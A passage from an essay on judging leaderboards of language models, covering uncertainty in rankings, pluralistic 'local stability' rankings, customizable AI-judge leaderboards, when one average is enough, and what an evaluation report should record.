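| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 1 (1–7) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–7) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10–10) | 8 (2–10) | 9 (7–10) |

On maths, six of the ten models could be the best, so choosing Qwen-Max just because it ranked first would be a mistake if another of the six were much cheaper. But the data support choosing Grok-4 over Qwen-Max for prompts tagged only with specificity.

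The ranges are probably too narrow. The researchers treated each turn of a conversation as an independent vote, although the same person cast every vote in that conversation. They also calculated 100 ranges, one for each of ten models under each of ten tags, so about five could miss the true rank by chance. Real prompts often have several tags, and the method assumes the tags' effects add up. Grok-4 ranked fifth for code alone but last, with no uncertainty, for a combination of six tags meant to represent complex coding. A buyer should check that result on real coding tasks before relying on it.

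Avelar Menendez and colleagues also ranked five older models separately for prompts of different lengths. For prompts of fewer than 14 tokens, a version of GPT-4 was clearly first and Vicuna clearly last. For prompts of more than 1,127 tokens, any of the five could have had any rank. Programming prompts are often much longer than that, so evaluators can't tell from these votes which of the five would be best for such prompts.

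### When groups want different models

If groups of users want different things, more data can't produce a model that everyone prefers. The usual Bradley–Terry ranking then favours models with a high average win rate, as the Borda result showed, and a large minority of users may like none of the top-ranked models.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* proposes a rule called local stability to prevent this. For every *k*, and for each model ranked below the top *k*, no more than 1/*k* of users may prefer that model to all of the top *k*.

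Suppose there are six models, and 60% of users prefer them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, while the other 40% prefer the reverse. The Bradley–Terry ranking follows the majority's order. The minority would rather have model 6 than either of the top two, but the rule allows this because they are less than half of users. For the top three, the limit falls to a third, which 40% exceeds, so the ranking breaks the rule. Moving model 6 to third place solves the problem, because everyone's favourite is then in the top three.

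Pairwise votes alone can't reveal this problem. The researchers describe a second population that would produce the same result in every head-to-head contest, even though everyone's favourite is already among models 1, 2 and 3. A leaderboard needs several votes from each person to tell the two populations apart. The proposed method chooses which pairs to show each user, and the number of votes it needs per user grows roughly in proportion to *k*. Arena typically gets only a few votes from each person, so it couldn't simply apply the method to its old votes.

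The researchers tested the idea on simulated users based on Arena's rankings for 20 categories of prompt. The Bradley–Terry ranking broke the rule for the top four and the top five when users stayed close to their category's ranking, but never when tastes varied widely within categories. The new methods satisfied the rule in every case. But the simulation assumes that each user belongs to one category, whereas a real person may ask about both code and recipes. The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than the simulated results. For a set of *k* models, it limits the share of dissatisfied users to a little over 16/*k*, which is more than 100% for sets of 16 or fewer and so guarantees nothing at those sizes.

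Local stability suits a leaderboard whose readers will try several models. It doesn't help a company that must pick one model for everybody, because with *k* = 1 the limit is 100% of users.

Another approach is to ask users what they want. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a leaderboard built from 522 everyday and creative prompts on 87 topics. Users choose topics and describe the kind of answer they prefer. An AI judge trained to apply such descriptions then ranks 12 models for each user.

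When the description asked for depth and detailed analysis, DeepSeek-R1 came first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last. When it asked for concise answers, they swapped places. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of −0.83, which means that about nine in ten pairs of models changed order. (This measure is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exact opposites.)

The reversal shows that the judge responds to the user's criteria, but not that people with those criteria would agree with its choices. The smaller of the two best judges picked the right answer about 95% of the time in tests. However, GPT-4o had written the test criteria after seeing both answers, which probably made the criteria easier to apply than a real user's description. The default length of the models' answers also explains much of the reversal. In the experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, preferences changed once the prompts said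 what kind of answer the user wanted. Someone who likes short answers may therefore do better to ask a strong model to be brief than to switch to a model that is brief by default.

### When one average is enough

A single average takes much less work than 20 separate estimates, and it is often stable. *DashArena* (2026) ranked eight models on how well they built interactive data dashboards, using 120 tasks and an AI judge. Removing any one topic changed the order of at most two of the 28 pairs of models, and no model moved more than two places. Random sets of 100 tasks always gave the same top three, although that is a weak test because each set contained most of the original 120. Huang found similar stability on the Open Agent leaderboard, where the top 12 systems stayed in the same order when each benchmark counted equally. That leaderboard publishes only grouped results, so Huang couldn't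 check the uncertainty from individual tasks.

Averages may be stable because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) cites strong evidence from Ilić (2023) that one general factor underlies scores on many benchmarks. But its own analysis suggested that TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, measures something different from most of the other benchmarks. The paper covers old models, but a buyer who cares mainly about accuracy should still be wary of an average dominated by other abilities.

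An average with fixed weights is also harder to manipulate. If two models are equally good in 20 strata, each will lead in about 10 of them by chance, and both companies can advertise their wins. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose and weight kinds of Arena prompts and see how the ranking changes. This is useful for someone who knows their own mix of work, but a salesperson could adjust the weights until the model they were selling came first.

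One average is enough when the same model leads in every kind of use that matters, or when no plausible change in how those uses are weighted would alter the decision. It is also enough when separate estimates predict held-out votes no better than the average does, provided there are enough votes for each kind of use to detect a difference that matters. And if both models would do the job and switching later is easy, finding the slightly better one may not be worth more testing.

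### What a report of quality should record

A result is hard to apply to other work without knowing how the evaluator got it. In one set of web tasks that Huang examined, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first when human experts did the judging, but GPT-4o came first when an AI model, GPT-4o mini, did. On τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by 18 to 20 points. On the same benchmark's telecom tasks, o4-mini's score ranged from 42% to 99%, depending on the mode in which the model ran. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led the four systems Huang compared, but o4-mini overtook it if saving a dollar per task was worth at least 5 points of success.

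A report should therefore record at least the following:

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Decision | Who will use the model, and for what |
| Served system | Model version, harness, reasoning effort, host, memory setting and test dates |
| Tasks | Their type and codebase, how the evaluator chose them, and whether she fixed the strata in advance |
| Prompts | Who wrote them, for which model, and how much practice the users had |
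| Judgment | Who or what decided success, by which criteria, and whether the judges knew the models' names |
| Amount of data | The number of tasks, people, votes and attempts in each stratum |
| Results | The estimate and interval for each stratum, any total with its weights, and the cost and time |
| Omissions | Any other models, prompts or strata that the evaluator tried |

A user describing an afternoon's work can be much briefer. She might write, "Fable 5.2 in Claude Code, high effort, fixed two of five old bugs in our 300,000-line Java system, one try each, checked with our own tests." That fits in a social media post, and other developers can judge from it whether their work is similar enough for her result to be relevant.
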